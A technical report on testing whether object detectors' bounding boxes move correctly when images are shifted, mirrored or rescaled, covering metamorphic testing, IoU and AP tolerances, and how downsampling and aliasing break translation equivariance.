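# Bounding-box equivariance in object detectors under translation, mirroring and rescaling

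## What a detector outputs and what equivariance asks of it

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of objects. Each object has a bounding box (an upright rectangle around it), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated cars, robots and medical imaging tools rely on detectors, and engineers usually judge them by how well their boxes agree with boxes that people have drawn by hand. Detectors should also be equivariant, which means that if someone shifts, mirrors or resizes the image, the boxes shift, mirror or resize with it. This requirement is simpler, and engineers can test it without hand-drawn boxes.

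A detector might report a car at (400, 300, 480, 420) in a road image 1280 pixels wide. The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box, in pixels from the top-left corner of the image. If we shift the whole picture seven pixels to the right, the car looks the same but sits seven pixels further right, so the detector should return (407, 300, 487, 420) with the same class and score. If it returns (402, 300, 487, 420) instead, at least one of the two boxes is wrong, and we know this without measuring where the car is.

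### From pixels to boxes

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, describe detectors as image-classification networks with extra modules attached. A typical detector has these parts:

- The backbone is the classification network. It consists mostly of convolutions, operations that slide a small filter over the image and compute one number at each position.
- The backbone's output is a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that encode what the image contains at each location. These grids are usually coarser than the image. The stride is the number of input pixels between neighbouring cells; in RetinaNet, a common detector, the finest grid that yields predictions has a stride of 8.
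- The prediction head turns the numbers at each cell into class scores and a box. It expresses the box relative to an anchor, which is a reference point or reference box at a fixed grid position.
- Neighbouring cells often produce several boxes for the same car, so a last step removes duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box and discards the others that overlap it strongly.

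Faster R-CNN first proposes regions, then classifies and refines each one, while RetinaNet predicts classes and boxes in a single pass. CenterNet uses no reference boxes, and instead of applying NMS it selects local peaks in a map of likely object centres.

The detector's head usually represents a box by its centre and size. *Consisaug* (2024), a paper on finding polyps in endoscopy images, writes the head's output for each candidate as four numbers: the displacement of the centre in x and y, and the scale coefficients for width and height. The position of the final box therefore depends on the anchor's place on the grid and the displacement that the network computes.

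### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the detector, x for an image and g for a transformation such as "move seven pixels to the right". Two properties need to be kept apart:

Invariance: f(g·x) = f(x)

Equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

An invariant output stays the same when the image is transformed, while an equivariant output changes with it, so that transforming the image and then detecting gives the same boxes as detecting first and then transforming the boxes. In the second formula, g moves pixels on the left and boxes on the right, which is why Cohen and Welling (2016) use two separate symbols in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. They also point out that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the operation on the output does nothing. They consider equivariance more useful for deep networks, because invariant features carry no information about whether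 the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. A detector needs equivariant boxes because an invariant box would stay at 400 wherever the car went.

A single detection needs both equivariance and invariance. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for detectors in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, while looking for safety requirements precise enough to test. Under a translation, they require the box's position to be equivariant, and the class and the box's width and height to be invariant. They also require the detector to report the same objects before and after the shift.

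Their paper leaves out the confidence score. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the mathematics, includes it. The survey represents a detection as (x, y, w, h, c), with position, width, height and score. A translation by (x′, y′) turns this into (x + x′, y + y′, w, h, c), leaving the score unchanged. This matters in practice because most systems drop boxes whose score falls below some threshold. If the score changes with the position of the car, the box can disappear, and then the condition on the list fails too.

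Hu and colleagues justify these requirements by arguing that a detector should cope with any change that would not alter human perception. That is a sensible basis for a shift of seven pixels, but it also limits the requirement, since nobody can recognise a car shrunk to a single pixel. For changes of size, which they also class as equivariant, the box's width and height must change along with its position.

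### One box under three transformations

In corner coordinates (x1, y1, x2, y2), the rules come to this:

| Transformation | New box | The car at (400, 300, 480, 420) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by (a, b), here (7, 0) | (x1 + a, y1 + b, x2 + a, y2 + b) | (407, 300, 487, 420) |
| Left-right mirroring, image width W = 1280 | (W − x2, y1, W − x1, y2) | (800, 300, 880, 420) |
| Scaling by s, here 0.5 | (s·x1, s·y1, s·x2, s·y2) | (200, 150, 240, 210) |

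Mirroring is the transformation that people get wrong. The car's right edge becomes its left edge, so the new x1 is 1280 − 480 = 800 and the new x2 is 1280 − 400 = 880. Without this swap, the box would have a negative width. Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.transforms.transform*, from the documentation of the Detectron2 detection toolkit, handles this in a general way by transforming all four corners of the box and taking the smallest and largest coordinates as the new edges.

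A comment in the same code also warns against mirroring box edges with the formula for pixel columns. Pixel columns are numbered from 0 to W − 1, so column i moves to column W − 1 − i in the mirror image. Box edges are positions on a continuous scale from 0 to W, so an edge at x moves to W − x. Anyone who uses the pixel formula for the box gets (799, 300, 879, 420), which is one pixel off, and will attribute the test's mistake to the detector.

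Mirroring looks simpler in the centre-and-size form that the head uses. The centre of the car moves from 440 to 840 and the width stays at 80. If the original anchor is at 436, the displacement is +4. The mirrored anchor is at 844, so the displacement has to be −4. Mirroring changes the sign of the horizontal displacement and leaves the vertical displacement, width and height as they are. *Consisaug* builds this rule into its training.

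Translation and scaling need less care. Manfredi and Wang shift an image by placing it at slightly different locations on a black background, so none of it is cut off. The x-coordinates of each box then increase by the number of pixels added on the left, and the y-coordinates by the number added at the top. For scaling, Facebook's code multiplies the box coordinates by the actual ratio of new to old image size. For example, an image 1280 pixels wide cannot shrink to exactly a third of its width. It becomes 427 pixels wide, so the correct horizontal factor is 427/1280.

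All three transformations have an inverse, so a tester can either apply the transformation to the old box or apply its inverse to the new one. The order matters when combining transformations. Mirroring the car image and then shifting it by seven pixels puts the left edge of the car's box at 807, while shifting first puts it at 793.

### Measuring agreement between boxes

Intersection over union (IoU), the standard measure of how well two boxes agree, is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

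Suppose the detector fails completely in the opening example and leaves the car's box at 400 although the image has moved by seven pixels. The reported and correct boxes are both 80 by 120 pixels, and they overlap in a strip 73 pixels wide. The shared area is 8,760 square pixels and the union is 10,440, which gives an IoU of 0.84. This looks fairly high even though the box did not move. For a distant car only 20 pixels wide, the same failure gives an IoU of 13/27, or 0.48.

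IoU itself does not change under any of the three transformations. Shifting and mirroring preserve areas, and scaling multiplies both the shared area and the union by s². It follows that NMS respects the three relations as long as its input does: if all candidate boxes move by the rules and keep their scores, the same candidates survive. (If two candidates have nearly equal scores, though, a minute change in either one can decide which box is left.)

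Researchers score a detector over a whole dataset with average precision (AP). They pool the predictions from all images and sort them by confidence. Starting from the most confident, they count a prediction as correct if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches a threshold and they have not matched that object to an earlier prediction. At each point in the list, they compute the precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). AP is precision averaged over all levels of recall, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) explains that the benchmark for COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

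With a threshold of 0.5, the box that stayed at 400 would still count as correct, and the one around the distant car would not. AP50 is therefore fairly insensitive to displaced boxes. It does react to scores, because a changed score moves a prediction up or down the pooled list. It also needs labels, whereas the IoU between two predictions can be computed without them.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

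Ordinary software testing compares a program's output with the correct output. The source of the correct output is called the oracle, and many programs, including detectors for road images, have no practical oracle. Hu and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on exactly what counts as a pedestrian, so a complete specification of a pedestrian detector may not be feasible. Human labels are a partial substitute, but they are slow to produce. *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022), a survey of training methods that need few labels, reports that drawing a single box takes up to 42 seconds, which makes it impossible to label every image a car's camera will record.

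Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester swaps the endpoints, runs the program again and compares the distances. If they differ, the program has a bug. A required relation like this between the outputs on related inputs is called a metamorphic relation.

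The swapped-path example is an invariance, since the distance should stay the same. In *HOMRS*, Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021) retell another example, closer to the case of boxes. A tester who does not know the sine of an angle x still knows that sin(x + π) = −sin(x), and can check whether the program's outputs satisfy this identity. Here the output has to change in a prescribed way. The relation f(g·x) = g·f(x) has the same form, with "add π" acting on the input and "flip the sign" acting on the output.

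Testing a detector for equivariance means running it on an image and on a transformed copy, then comparing the second list of boxes with the first list after applying the same transformation to it. Spieker and Gotlieb included left-right mirroring among the relations they tried on a detector. They compared AP on the original and transformed images, which requires labels, but the relation can be checked without them.

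A detector can pass such a test and still be wrong. One that returns an empty list for every image satisfies all three relations, and so does one that draws every box twice as wide as it should. Spieker and Gotlieb note more generally that passing a test raises confidence in a program but does not show that it is free of faults. Hu and colleagues add that only formal verification could prove that a detector meets such a requirement.

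A failed test is stronger evidence, but it does not identify the faulty output. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an invariance relation and YOLOv4, a detector from 2020. They added imperceptible noise to a street image. On the noisy version, the detector made a new mistake by labelling a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed on the clean version. Nobody could have determined from the inconsistency alone which output was correct in each case.

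### Why convolution raises the expectation

People expect detectors to pass the translation test because of a property of convolution. Let I be an image on a grid that extends without limit in all directions, ψ a filter, and L_t the operation that shifts an image by t, so that (L_t I)(u) = I(u − t). The convolution layer of a neural network computes (I ⋆ ψ)(u) = Σ_v I(v) ψ(v − u), where the sum runs over all grid positions v. Cohen and Welling show what happens when the image shifts first:

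((L_t I) ⋆ ψ)(u) = Σ_v I(v − t) ψ(v − u) = Σ_v I(v) ψ(v + t − u)

= Σ_v I(v) ψ(v − (u − t)) = (I ⋆ ψ)(u − t) = (L_t (I ⋆ ψ))(u)

The only substantive step is the second equality, which replaces v by v + t throughout the sum. On an infinite grid this doesn't change the result, because the sum covers every position either way. Shifting and convolving therefore commute, meaning the feature map of the shifted image is the shifted feature map.

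Between convolutions, networks apply the same nonlinear function to each cell separately, which also commutes with shifting. A stack of these layers is therefore equivariant to shifts too. *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018) proves a converse: for translations and a wide family of other symmetries, a network of this kind is equivariant only if its linear layers are convolutions in a suitably general sense.

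In an idealised detector whose grid is as fine as the image, a head that computes a displacement d at cell u places the centre of the box at u + d. If the image shifts by t, the head produces the same output at cell u + t, so the centre is u + t + d and the box has moved by exactly t. Gerken and colleagues describe a simple detector of this type, whose equivariance comes from its construction rather than from training data.

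The algebra holds only for translation. A mirrored image gives a mirrored feature map only if the filters are suitably symmetric. The algebra also assumes a grid without edges and a feature map with a stride of 1, and practical detectors have neither. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) reports that moving the input by one pixel can strongly change a text detector's detections, despite the common assumption that stacked convolutions are shift equivariant. Manfredi and Wang found the same sensitivity to one-pixel shifts in RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet.

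## Turning the three relations into a pass-or-fail test

The relation f(g·x) = g·f(x) requires two lists of boxes to be the same. But a real detector computes coordinates as long decimal fractions, and it may return eleven boxes for an image and twelve for its transformed copy. The tester therefore needs rules for matching boxes and for how much matched boxes may differ. These rules strongly affect how many violations the test finds.

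### The procedure

For a detector f, an image x and a transformation g, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on x and keep the boxes whose score reaches a confidence threshold. Call this list A.
2. Run the detector on g·x with the same threshold.
3. Map the boxes from step 2 back with the inverse of g. Call this list B.
4. Remove objects to which the relation does not apply, such as those that the border cuts off in either image.
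5. Pair the boxes in A with those in B by overlap, using each box at most once.
6. For each pair, compare the four edges, the class and the score.
7. Count the boxes left over in A (lost objects) and in B (new objects).
8. Pass the image if all differences are within tolerance and no box is left over.

Suppose the detector reports a car at (400, 300, 480, 420) with a score of 0.92 and a pedestrian at (600, 310, 620, 360) with a score of 0.51. On a copy shifted seven pixels to the right, it reports only the car, at (409, 300, 487, 420), so the pedestrian counts as lost. Mapping the car's box back gives (402, 300, 480, 420). Its left edge is two pixels off, and its IoU with the original box is 78/80, or 0.975.

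Mapping list A forward instead gives the same IoU values. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Positive Bounding Boxes for Balanced Training of Object Detectors*, prove this for shifts and scaling. Distances in pixels, however, depend on the direction of mapping, because one pixel in a half-size copy corresponds to two in the original.

### Matching and the confidence threshold

Matching has to be one to one, because otherwise duplicates go unnoticed. If the detector draws two boxes around the car in the copy, both overlap the original box, and a looser rule would accept both. Taking the pair with the highest overlap first is usually good enough, but in a crowd it can pair a person with a neighbour, so an assignment that maximises total overlap is safer. The matching rule from AP is a poor choice because it starts with the most confident prediction, so changes in score can affect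 which boxes are matched.

It's also better to ignore the class when matching boxes. Manfredi and Wang show an animal that RetinaNet labels as an elephant in one image and as a cow in a copy shifted by at most one pixel. It is more accurate to count this as one animal whose class changed than as one lost elephant and one new cow, which is the result if only boxes of the same class can match.

The overlap needed for a match should be well below the overlap needed for a pass. Otherwise the test would record every badly displaced box as a disappearance.

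The confidence threshold can also exaggerate a small change in score or hide a large one. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop in the pedestrian's score from 0.51 to 0.49 deletes the box, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 changes nothing in the list. A tester who wants to know how much the network's output moved can search for partners at a lower threshold, say 0.3, and report the change in score separately. But if a car's software discards everything below 0.5, the rest of the software never receives the pedestrian's box, so the test should use that same threshold.

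A slightly low score does not explain every lost box. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) altered objects and backgrounds in COCO photographs and ran five detectors with a fixed threshold of 0.25. Their analysis suggests that the detectors produced no usable candidate for most of the missed objects, in which case lowering the threshold would recover few of them.

### How much difference to allow

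A test that demands exact equality would fail nearly every detector. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and shifting an image can change the order in which numbers are added, which leads to tiny differences in the output. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) instead measure how often a model's outputs agree when the image has barely changed. They use that rate as a baseline and require at least as much agreement over the whole range of allowed changes.

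Measuring the baseline at the smallest change works for gradual changes like fog or blur, but I would not use this method for shifts without modification. A one-pixel shift is about the smallest possible and already disrupts the output of real detectors, so the baseline would include the failure the test is meant to detect. Running the detector twice on the unshifted image gives a cleaner baseline.

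A single minimum IoU, the obvious tolerance for displaced boxes, allows much larger pixel errors for large objects than for small ones. If a box of width w moves sideways by d pixels, its IoU with the original is (w − d)/(w + d). For d = 1, the IoU is 0.82 for a 10×10 box and 0.98 for a 100×100 box. A minimum IoU of 0.9 allows a sideways error of up to w/19, which is about half a pixel for the 10×10 box and 21 pixels for a truck 400 pixels wide.

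AP has the same property because it relies on IoU. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured this by moving boxes while leaving the images alone. He took the labelled boxes of the COCO validation set, treated them as predictions with a score of 1, and moved each by one pixel in a random direction (sideways, up, down or diagonally). He then did the same with the predictions of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines the shape of each object. AP fell by these amounts:

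| Score | Labelled boxes moved by one pixel | Mask R-CNN's boxes moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| AP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds | 23.8% | 8.4% |
| AP50 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| AP75 (IoU of at least 0.75) | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| AP, large objects | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| AP, medium objects | 13.4% | 5.9% |
| AP, small objects (area below 32² pixels) | 41.7% | 23.1% |

(The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 23%.) With a two-pixel shift, the overall losses grow to 41.6% for the labelled boxes and 20.1% for Mask R-CNN's boxes.

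The arithmetic above explains most of this pattern. A 10×10 box that moves one pixel sideways still passes seven of the ten thresholds. If it moves one pixel diagonally, its IoU drops to 81/119, or 0.68, and it passes only four. A 100×100 box passes all ten either way. Labelled boxes lose more than Mask R-CNN's because they start from a perfect score, whereas many of the model's boxes already failed the strictest thresholds before the move. The move will also have brought some of those boxes closer to the correct position.

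Since no image changed in this experiment, the figures describe the measure and not any detector's equivariance, but they help in interpreting other results. Mask R-CNN loses only 1.5% of its AP50 when every box is moved by one pixel. If its AP50 drops much more than that after a one-pixel image shift, the likely reasons are lost boxes, changed scores or larger box displacements.

Changing a box's size lowers AP less than moving the box does. When Borji held the top-left corner fixed and moved the opposite corner by one pixel, the AP of Mask R-CNN's boxes fell by about 4%, and by about 8% for small objects.

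A tester can instead set the tolerance in pixels per edge and use the same value for objects of all sizes. Studies of mirroring often report a distance of this kind, called the mirror error. But an error of three pixels is trivial for the truck and serious for a box ten pixels wide. The right tolerance depends on what the boxes are for, and some tests count only failures that affect safety. For a general test, I think it is best to report both the IoU and the edge errors, separately for each size of object.

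### Producing the transformed copy

There are several ways to shift an image, and each changes something besides the position of its contents.

Manfredi and Wang's black canvas keeps every pixel of the image, whereas cropping even a thin strip could remove part of an object. But the canvas adds an artificial black edge that is rare in training images. Shifting the image also widens the black margin on one side and narrows it on the other, so the objects move relative to both the canvas border and the network's grid.

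Cropping two windows from a larger photograph avoids the black edge. The second window starts seven pixels further left, so the scene appears seven pixels further right in it. But the second window also loses seven columns of pixels on the right and gains seven new ones on the left. If a detection changes, the cause could be the shift or the different content.

Wrapping around moves the columns that leave on the right to the left side of the image, so no pixels are lost or added. The proof that convolution commutes with shifting then holds exactly if the network's filters wrap around too, but standard detectors pad the border with zeros. Wrapping also creates a seam where the old left and right edges meet, and it can split objects. In an image 1280 pixels wide, if a car spans columns 1240 to 1278, a shift of seven columns to the right would move its last five columns to the opposite side.

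I would use the canvas for small shifts and repeat the test with crops. A violation that appears with both methods is unlikely to come from the black edge or from missing content. Running the image through the same software with a shift of zero pixels is an easy extra check, because any difference it produces must come from the software.

Mirroring loses no pixels, but the formula for mirroring a box edge is W − x, while the formula for a pixel column is W − 1 − x. A tester who uses the pixel-column formula on box edges shifts every mirrored box by one pixel. If the test requires an IoU of at least 0.9, every object less than 19 pixels wide will then fail.

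Mirroring a box that covers the whole image reveals this mistake. The correct formula leaves the box in place, while the wrong one moves its left and right edges from 0 and W to −1 and W − 1. Mirroring a box twice doesn't reveal the mistake, because both formulas return the original box. Such mistakes occur in established software. *The Devil is in the Details* (2019) finds biased coordinate transformations in the standard data processing for human pose estimation, which locates joints instead of boxes. Correcting them improved accuracy.

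Rescaling an image always requires resampling, which computes new pixel values from the old ones. Halving the width and height merges each group of four pixels into one and permanently removes fine detail. The detector then receives less information about every object, so it may lose a box because of the missing detail rather than a failure to handle size.

Many detection programs resize each image to a fixed size before passing it to the network. The detector that Spieker and Gotlieb tested works on images of 640 by 640 pixels. If a tester halves a photograph's width and height, the program may undo the change, and the test then passes without checking how the network handles rescaling. Resizing to 640 pixels also turns a one-pixel shift in a 1280-pixel image into a half-pixel shift at the network's input. The tester therefore has to control the size of the image that the network receives,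 not just the size of the file.

### When the relation itself is wrong

Sometimes a detector should violate the relation as written. Mirroring turns a "turn left" arrow into a "turn right" arrow, so a detector with separate classes for the two should predict a different class. The test can account for this by letting g act on the class as well as the box. This doesn't work for text, because a mirrored word is usually not a word. We can still expect a detector to draw a box around it, but not to read it. A mirrored street scene shows traffic on the wrong side of the road. People would still see every car, so the rule for boxes still applies, but any output that depends on the driving side has to change.

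Mirrored photographs also differ from ordinary ones in ways that people hardly notice. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell mirrored Instagram photographs from unmirrored ones. The networks were right 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from traces of JPEG compression near the borders, and it fell to 80% when the researchers used random crops to suppress them. The networks also used visible clues such as text, shirt collars and the way people hold guitars. A network trained and tested on images without text still reached 74%.

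A violation caused by the detector reacting to compression traces is real, but it has little to do with how the detector handles left and right. Saving the mirrored copy as a JPEG adds new traces, so a tester should store copies without lossy compression.

Objects at the border complicate the test under every transformation that moves content in or out of view. If a crop cuts off half a car, the correct box covers only the remaining half and no longer matches the shifted original box. One can trim the expected box to the visible area, but the detector's confidence may reasonably drop when only half the car is visible. It is simpler to leave such objects out, as Zlotnikov and colleagues do when they move objects within a photograph. They discard cases where the object would extend past the border or overlap another one.

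Shrinking is the hardest case because it has no natural cut-off. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank one object per photograph without changing the rest of the scene, the number of missed objects rose by an average of 106%, ranging from 41% to 168% across the five detectors. Enlarging objects reduced misses by 8.5%. The researchers consider it plausible that some of the shrunken objects contained too little detail to be detected. An unusually small object in an unchanged scene also differs from a distant object or a resized photograph, so the 106% figure does not measure how detectors respond to rescaling the whole image.

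One way to set a limit is to measure human performance. In a 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. For eight kinds of change to the images, they determined the amount at which people's answers became significantly worse. A limit measured on one kind of image does not apply to another. On the paper's scale of visual change from 0 to 1, people tolerated artificial frost up to 0.84 on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, but only up to 0.61 on the much coarser images of CIFAR-10.

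The eight changes included blur, noise and brightness, but none was geometric, and the scale suits changes like these rather than shifts or resizing. The task was also classification, so the experiment produced no limit for boxes. The same method could supply one if testers showed people objects at decreasing sizes, found the size at which they stop recognising them, and tested the detector only above that size. A limit for box edges would also require data on how precisely people place them. Until someone collects such data, a minimum size in pixels remains a matter of judgement, and the tester should publish it with the results.

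### Published tests of this form

Spieker and Gotlieb applied seven relations to a pre-trained detector on 5,000 COCO photographs. Three moved the boxes along with the image by mirroring it left to right, turning it upside down or rotating it by up to 90 degrees. Another slanted the image, and the rest blurred it, removed its colours or inverted them. An image failed if the transformation lowered its AP by more than 0.05.

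Four of the seven relations failed on over 70% of the images, and rotation failed most often. Left-right mirroring was among the three that failed least often. The paper attributes a similar result for an image classifier to training data that contain objects facing both ways.

The rotation result probably overstates the problem. Shifting, mirroring and scaling keep an upright rectangle upright, but rotation does not. If we rotate an 80×120 box by 10 degrees and draw an upright box around its corners, the new box measures about 100×132. For an oval object that filled the original box, the tightest upright box after rotation is only about 81×119. The IoU between the two upright boxes is 0.74, so a perfect detector would miss the stricter AP thresholds.

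Their pass rule is also lenient in some respects. It ignores improvements, so a detector that does much better on the mirrored image passes even though its output has changed. An image whose original AP was below 0.05 cannot fail.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, built a similar test for traffic-light detectors. Their relation compares the transformed output τ(m[i]) with the output on the transformed image m[τ(i)], which is f(g·x) = g·f(x) in different notation. Three of their twelve transformations are geometric:

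- Moving cuts out a traffic light, fills the gap and pastes the light back one box-width to the side.
- Rotating turns a light by 90 degrees in whichever direction keeps the red bulb at the top or left. An arrow that meant "go left" then means "go straight", and they change the label to match.
- Scaling adds invented surroundings to the image and shrinks the result to the original size, as if the camera were further away. For an image 1280 pixels wide, this reduces everything to 80%.

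They tested four detectors on two collections of road images. On average, AP dropped by 17.1% after scaling and by 63.9% after rotation. Scaling is the closest match to this report's rescaling relation because it resizes the whole scene. The results for rotation and moving are harder to interpret. On the larger collection, reviewers judged between 32% and 56% of the images from each of these two transformations to be unnatural, compared with less than 10% for scaling. The detectors lost less AP once the unnatural images were removed, so part of the drop came from the editing.

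Lu and colleagues chose AP as their criterion for equality because it tolerates small box drifts, but I think it tolerates too much. If an image contains two cars of the same size, and the detector finds only the left one in the original and only the right one in the transformed copy, with the same score and equally good boxes, the two AP values are identical even though both cars violate the relation. AP also needs labels, and the main advantage of a metamorphic test is that it doesn't need them. Manfredi and Wang's AP variation needs labels too, but it at least searches for the best and worst shift of each image.

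*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. Each of its rules pairs an image transformation with a required relation between the body points predicted before and after it, and an error metric determines whether the predictions violate the rule. The procedure at the start of this section does the same for bounding boxes.

### What a pass is worth

The relations are necessary but not sufficient for a correct detector. A detector that always returns an empty list passes because there are no pairs to compare and no boxes left over. Raising the confidence threshold can bring any detector closer to this case. At a threshold of 0.99, most detectors return very few boxes and have very few violations.

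A test that only looks at changes can pass a model that is usually wrong, even if the test uses labels. Hu and colleagues' 2022 paper has two requirements: accuracy must not fall after the transformation, which requires labels to check, and predictions must stay the same, which does not. In their worked example, a classifier labels a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. It meets the first requirement despite being wrong about most of the images, but fails the second because one of its six predictions changed.

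The tester should report violation counts alongside the number of boxes and an ordinary accuracy score. When comparing two detectors, the tester should first set their thresholds so that both find the same share of labelled objects. Otherwise the detector that finds fewer objects has an advantage.

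## How downsampling and prediction grids break translation equivariance

Convolution commutes with shifting as long as the network computes a value at every pixel. To save time and memory, detectors instead halve the width and height of their feature maps several times, usually by keeping only every second value in each direction. Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, and Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, traced image classifiers' sensitivity to one-pixel shifts back to this step. Detectors use the same networks as backbones, so they have the same problem, and their prediction grids add others.

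### Keeping every second value

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by dividing it into blocks and keeping the largest value in each block. Zhang illustrates what goes wrong with a row of eight numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Pooling in pairs gives the maximum of (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is 0, 1, 0, 1. Now move the row one place to the right and let the last number wrap around to the front:

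1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1

The pairs are now (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. No shift turns 0, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1. The output no longer alternates and its average has doubled, although the input contains the same numbers in the same order.

Moving the row by two places preserves equivariance. The row becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and pooling gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original output moved by one cell.

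Zhang splits max-pooling into two operations to find which one breaks equivariance. The first slides a window of two numbers along the row and takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This operation is equivariant, like any other that treats all positions alike. The second discards every other value, keeping 0, 1, 0, 1 if it starts with the first value and 1, 1, 1, 1 if it starts with the second. The shift determines which of these two halves remains.

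Many backbones shrink their maps with strided convolution instead, which moves the filter two pixels at a time. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, treat this as an ordinary convolution followed by the same kind of discarding, so the same argument applies. Let r(u) be the feature that the layer would compute at every position u, and let y(n) = r(sn) be the values it keeps with a stride of s. If the image shifts by t, the full feature map shifts too, and the layer now outputs

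r(sn − t)

If t = sk for some whole number k, then r(sn − t) = r(s(n − k)) = y(n − k), which is the old output moved by k cells. If t is not a multiple of s, then sn − t is never a multiple of s. The layer then outputs only values that it discarded before the shift, which need not resemble the ones it kept.

### Which shifts survive

The strides of successive layers multiply. After five halvings of resolution, neighbouring cells in the coarsest feature map are 2⁵ = 32 input pixels apart, so only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels moves that map by a whole number of cells.

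Zhang confirmed this layer by layer in VGG, a classification network with five pooling steps. He used tiny images and made both the shifts and the filters wrap around to remove border effects. All layers before the first subsampling step were perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance held only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each later step doubled that number. Borders aside, a network with a total stride of s is guaranteed to be equivariant only for shifts by multiples of s.

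Simoncelli and colleagues stated this principle before these networks existed, in a 1992 paper that Azulay and Weiss quote: "We cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling". *Faster R-CNN* (2015) presents translation invariance as an important property of its region proposals, meaning that the proposals move with the object. A footnote limits this property to shifts "up to the network's total stride", which is 16 pixels for the networks used in the paper.

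Many current detectors predict on three grids, with strides of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Equivariance holds only if the shift is a multiple of all three strides, which is true of one horizontal shift in 32, or one in 1,024 if the image can also move vertically. Using only the finest grid does not necessarily help, because many detectors enlarge their coarse feature maps and merge them into the fine ones before predicting.

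A detector's response to an object can depend on the object's sampling phase, meaning its position modulo the stride. The left edge of the car from the earlier examples, at x = 400, has a phase of 0 on the grids with strides 8 and 16 and a phase of 16 on the grid with stride 32. If the image moves seven pixels to the right, the phases become 7, 7 and 23. The car is then in a different position relative to each grid, and the network may handle it quite differently.

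Strides are measured in pixels of the network's input, not of the image file. *Faster R-CNN* enlarges a typical photograph before processing it, so its stride of 16 corresponds to about 10 pixels in the original.

Two experiments by Azulay and Weiss support the diagnosis. In the first, they trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers and shifted the image by one pixel. The predicted class changed less than 5% of the time with early layers, and more often with deeper ones. The second experiment is more convincing, because deeper layers differ from early ones in more than subsampling. They trained two similar networks on small images, one with subsampling and one without. Both classified about 80% of the images correctly, but only the one without subsampling gave the same answer wherever the object was. They add that leaving out subsampling does not seem feasible for larger images.

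A classifier can try to avoid the problem by averaging its last feature map, since an average ignores position. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added such averages to VGG. The network became less sensitive to shifts of up to 50 pixels, but a periodic sensitivity remained. They attribute it to the pooling windows, which line up with their old positions only when the shift is a multiple of the window size. Averaging cannot restore values that pooling has discarded. A detector also could not average over the whole map, because it would lose the objects' positions.

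### Aliasing

The more fine detail a feature map contains, the more the discarded values can differ from the retained ones. According to the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples determine a signal completely if its shortest ripple gets more than two samples per cycle. With a stride of 2, this requires every ripple in the map to be more than four cells long. Shorter ripples can produce the same samples as longer ones, so fine detail appears as false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing.

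In Zhang's example, the row of maxima before subsampling is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, with an average of 0.75. One component of this row alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. Keeping every second value samples that component only at −0.25 or only at +0.25, so it looks like a constant and shifts the average from 0.75 to either 0.5 or 1.

If the map is smooth enough that the values between samples can be calculated, a shift changes the individual samples but not the information they carry. Azulay and Weiss call such a map "shiftable", a term they take from Simoncelli and colleagues, and prove that the sum over it stays the same wherever the object is. This is enough for a classifier that averages its last map, but a detector needs more, because its head has to compute the right box from samples that vary with the object's position.

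Feature maps in trained networks are often not smooth. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a unit that detects one part of an object and responds only when the part is exactly in the centre of its window. On a grid with a stride of 2, the unit responds when the part is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one.

In a linear network, blurring the map before subsampling would prevent aliasing. But networks also apply a nonlinear activation function to each value, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. These functions create sharp corners, which add fine detail to the map. At full resolution, this doesn't break equivariance to whole-pixel shifts, because the function treats every pixel alike. On a coarse grid, the new detail may be too fine to represent.
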